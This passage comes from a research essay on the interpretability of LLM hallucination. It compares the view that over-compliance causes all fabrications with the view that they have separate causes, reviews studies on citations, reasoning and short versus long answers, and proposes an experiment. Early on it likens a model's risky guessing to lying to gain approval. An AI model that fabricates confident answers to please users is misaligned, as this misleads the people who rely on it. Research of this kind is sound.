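If a single tendency drives many errors, researchers can study it wherever it is easiest to measure. Gao and colleagues propose that this tendency is over-compliance, and treat risky guessing as one example of it. They compare it to lying to make others think well of you.

This proposal allows false answers to have different sources. Claude probably drew on different stored information when it said that Michael Batkin plays chess and when it said that Karpathy wrote a famous paper, but it should have declined to answer in both cases. A repair that made models decline more readily could prevent both errors.

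Vaddi and Vaddi take the opposite view, suggesting that the search for universal features may be misguided. But their neuron lists vary a good deal even within a domain. When they repeated the selection with different random seeds, any two lists shared on average 47% of the neurons that appeared in either. A small overlap between domains would therefore be weak evidence that the causes differ.

Cavus and colleagues suggest more specific experiments on three neurons, such as silencing them one at a time. Their method selected one of these neurons, in layer 16 of Gemma 3 4B, for both trivia and biomedical questions, and selected it again for biomedical questions in MedGemma. The researchers don't claim that this neuron produces hallucinations. Its appearance in MedGemma is only modest evidence of a general mechanism, because MedGemma is a version of the same model and all the questions were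 short.

A tendency to answer rather than decline is a less natural explanation for errors on things the model knows. If a model writes 17 × 24 = 398 but gets the product right when asked separately, the best repair is for it to write 408, not to decline. Composition failures are also best repaired with the right answer. Supporters of a common cause could reply that declining is still better than giving a false answer, and that the tendency needn't explain every error to be worth studying first. That is reasonable, but the strength of their case depends on the share of errors the tendency explains, which no published study seems to have measured across different kinds of fabrication.

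### Separate causes and separate repairs

Liu and colleagues argue in *HalluWorld* that misreading a fact, misremembering an earlier decision and trusting false information are different failures that need different repairs. Some of the best support comes from their tests of extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. The table shows the percentage of false answers about the simulated rooms.

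| Model | Reading what is in view, without thinking | With thinking | Cause and effect, without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 20.1 | 25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 19.7 | 24.0 |

In both models, extended thinking reduced the first kind of error but increased the second, so a researcher who tested only one kind of question would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

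Training may also help with one kind of error and make another worse. Chen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-14B with a version trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning version got far fewer references completely right. The researchers suggest this training favours the structure of reasoning over memorised facts. The two versions may differ in other parts of their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning to reason.

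One difficulty with studying each kind separately is knowing where to stop dividing. Citation errors already split into five fields, and each field could split again by subject. Different error rates don't prove that two kinds have separate mechanisms, because a single mechanism may fail more often on harder questions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also discusses the problem that humans define the tasks. A model may not divide its work into "recall", "citation" and "reasoning" as we do.

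One practical rule is to separate two kinds of fabrication only when a repair that works for one fails or does harm for the other. By that standard, errors in reading a scene and errors in predicting cause and effect are separate kinds in *HalluWorld*. The evidence for separating the citation fields is weaker, because silencing the neurons for each field had small, uncertain effects.

### Starting with the most common or harmful errors

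*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker et al., 2022) argues that interpretability research should produce tools that help engineers diagnose and fix real problems. For hallucination, that would mean starting with frequent or harmful errors, such as false references in court filings, even if they take a lot of work to label.

The survey also explains how convenient tasks can mislead a whole field. If researchers mainly present their best examples, methods that work only on simple parts of a model will look successful, and other researchers will build on them. The survey recommends testing methods on tasks chosen at random or for their difficulty, and stating clearly where a method fails. Researchers could do this by drawing errors at random from real conversations instead of relying on trivia questions. Sharkey and colleagues call a similar problem "streetlight interpretability", after the story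 of someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because it is too dark to look anywhere else.

However, a harmful error can be impossible to explain with current methods. Simple problems have also led to useful theories in many sciences, some with uses nobody could have predicted. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the search for deep causal theories on these grounds, and compares doing without them to doing epidemiology without genetics. But it also urges researchers to analyse problems that matter, not only toy ones. Räuker and colleagues accept that some exploratory work is valuable, so the dispute is mostly about how much to do.

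A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on:

expected value of a study = chance of success × share of harm it would explain

Suppose, with invented numbers, that recall errors cause 10% of the harm from hallucination and false citations cause 60%, and that a study of recall has a 50% chance of success and a study of citations has a 15% chance. The expected share of harm explained is 0.5 × 10% = 5% for the recall study and 0.15 × 60% = 9% for the citation study, so citations should come first. But if an explanation of recall also accounted for half of the false citations, the recall study's share would be 0.5 × (10% + 30%) = 20%, and recall should come first. The order therefore depends on how much an explanation of one kind also explains the other.

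The work of labelling matters too, but researchers can reduce it. Automatic checks of references already agree fairly well with experts, and the worlds in *HalluWorld* produce labels automatically. Räuker and colleagues also favour tests in which someone deliberately plants a flaw in a model and researchers try to find it. If researchers trained a model to invent references on certain topics, they would know in advance where to expect errors. But a planted flaw may work differently from one that arises in ordinary training.

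### A study that could test these positions

A useful study would take one model and one set of published papers, and give the model four tasks that all need the same fact. Here the fact is that Ian Goodfellow is the first author of "Generative adversarial nets":

| Task | Example prompt | What the researchers mark |
|---|---|---|
| Single attribute | Who is the first author of "Generative adversarial nets"? | The name |
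| Full reference | Write the full reference for "Generative adversarial nets". | The first author's name |
| Two-step question | Where did the first author of "Generative adversarial nets" take a doctorate? | The university |
| Written argument | Explain whether "Generative adversarial nets" and "Explaining and harnessing adversarial examples" have the same first author. | The name given for the first paper, then the conclusion |

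A catalogue of papers would supply the correct names, so three of the tasks could use the same label. For the two-step question, the researchers would first check that the model knows both the author and where the author took a doctorate, using attempts kept out of the main test. They would use the same papers in the other tasks, plus a second set whose authors the model doesn't know, so that the study also covers missing knowledge.

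The researchers would take equal numbers of right and wrong attempts from each task, where possible using repeated attempts at the same paper. Otherwise, a detector could score well just by recognising the task or an obscure paper.

Length is harder to match. Researchers could put fixed filler text before the shorter answers so that the marked words come after a similar amount of text in every task. They could also run the short tasks without the filler to check whether it changes the results.

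They would then train a detector on each task and test it on all four, which gives 16 scores. They would also try three kinds of intervention:

- Copy the internal state at the end of the paper's title from the single-attribute question into the other prompts. This tests whether those tasks fail to retrieve what the simple question retrieves.
- Weaken the signals found in the single-attribute task that make the model answer instead of declining, and see what happens in all four tasks.
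- Select neurons that predict errors in each task and silence them in the other three.

Each intervention needs a matched random control. If the intervention silences neurons, the control silences the same number of randomly chosen neurons that are in the same layers and usually about as active. If it copies a state, the control copies the state from another paper's title instead. The researchers would count correct answers, false answers and refusals separately.

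The study would have to be fairly large. With about 100 answers per condition, as in the interventions on citation neurons, it could reliably detect only changes of about 20 percentage points or more when accuracy is near 50%. Detecting a 5-point change would take about 1,600 answers per condition, assuming independent answers, the usual 0.05 significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. Testing the same papers with and without the intervention would reduce the number of answers needed.

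| Result | Likely meaning | What to study first |
|---|---|---|
| The copied state corrects errors in the other three tasks | They fail to retrieve something that the simple question retrieves | Recall |
| Weakening the tendency to answer reduces false answers in all four tasks, mainly through refusals | The same tendency affects whether the model answers in each task | That tendency, in whichever task is easiest |
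| Detectors transfer but interventions do not | The tasks share a symptom, such as uncertainty | Each kind separately for causes, though one detector may be enough |
| Interventions transfer but detectors do not | The tasks share a cause, but the detectors rely on details of their own task | Recall or the shared tendency, depending on which intervention worked |
| Each intervention works only on its own task | The causes probably differ | Each kind separately |
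| Findings on recall apply to references but not to two-step questions or arguments | Retrieval is similar, but the model has other problems when it uses a fact | Recall for references, and the other two separately |
| No intervention beats its random control, even on its own task | The methods are too weak | No conclusion |

These results would show how much a study of recall is likely to reveal about the other errors, which is the number missing from the calculation above, but finding out which errors are most common or harmful would take data from real use. The design also doesn't test how a model invents a paper, because it supplies each title. Another task could ask the model to cite a paper on a given topic, but the researchers would have to check each reference after the model wrote it.

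### The closest published study

No published study seems to compare all four tasks. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) come closest in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, by comparing models' short and long answers about the same facts. For example, a model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that, but get it wrong when writing about his life. They took 600 topics from Wikipedia, half popular and half obscure, and wrote five questions about each. They asked 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters each question alone, then all five in a single query.

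Nearly all the models were more accurate on the single questions. In 73% to 78% of cases, the short and long answers were either both right or both wrong. If a model got 40% of short answers and 35% of long ones right and the two were unrelated, the answers would match only 53% of the time (0.40 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.65). So results on short questions are some evidence about longer answers, although in most of the matches both answers were wrong.

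Accuracy in the long answers fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. A correct answer was also more likely after a run of correct answers, a pattern the researchers call momentum. Some of this momentum may come from the topics, since a model tends to get more facts right about a famous topic than about an obscure one.

The researchers then looked inside the models. They silenced one component at a time and measured how much this changed the model's score for the correct token:

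importance = |original score − score with the component silenced| / |original score|

From these values they assembled small sets of components that could reproduce each answer. The sets for the short and long answers were more similar when both answers were right or both were wrong. A classifier that used six measures of similarity predicted whether the two answers would match in this way with 78% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85. If about 75% of the test cases were matches, always predicting a match would be about 75% accurate, so 78% would be only a small improvement. The AUROC doesn't depend on that proportion, so it is better evidence that internal similarity helps predict whether the answers match.

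This is still a correlation, because Obaid ul Islam and colleagues didn't test whether a change that corrects the short answer also corrects the long one. Their long queries also ask for a list of facts without requiring the model to combine them. But their 3,000 short questions already have checked answers, so other researchers could use the same facts to build two-step questions and written arguments. Testing full references would require a new set of questions about published papers.
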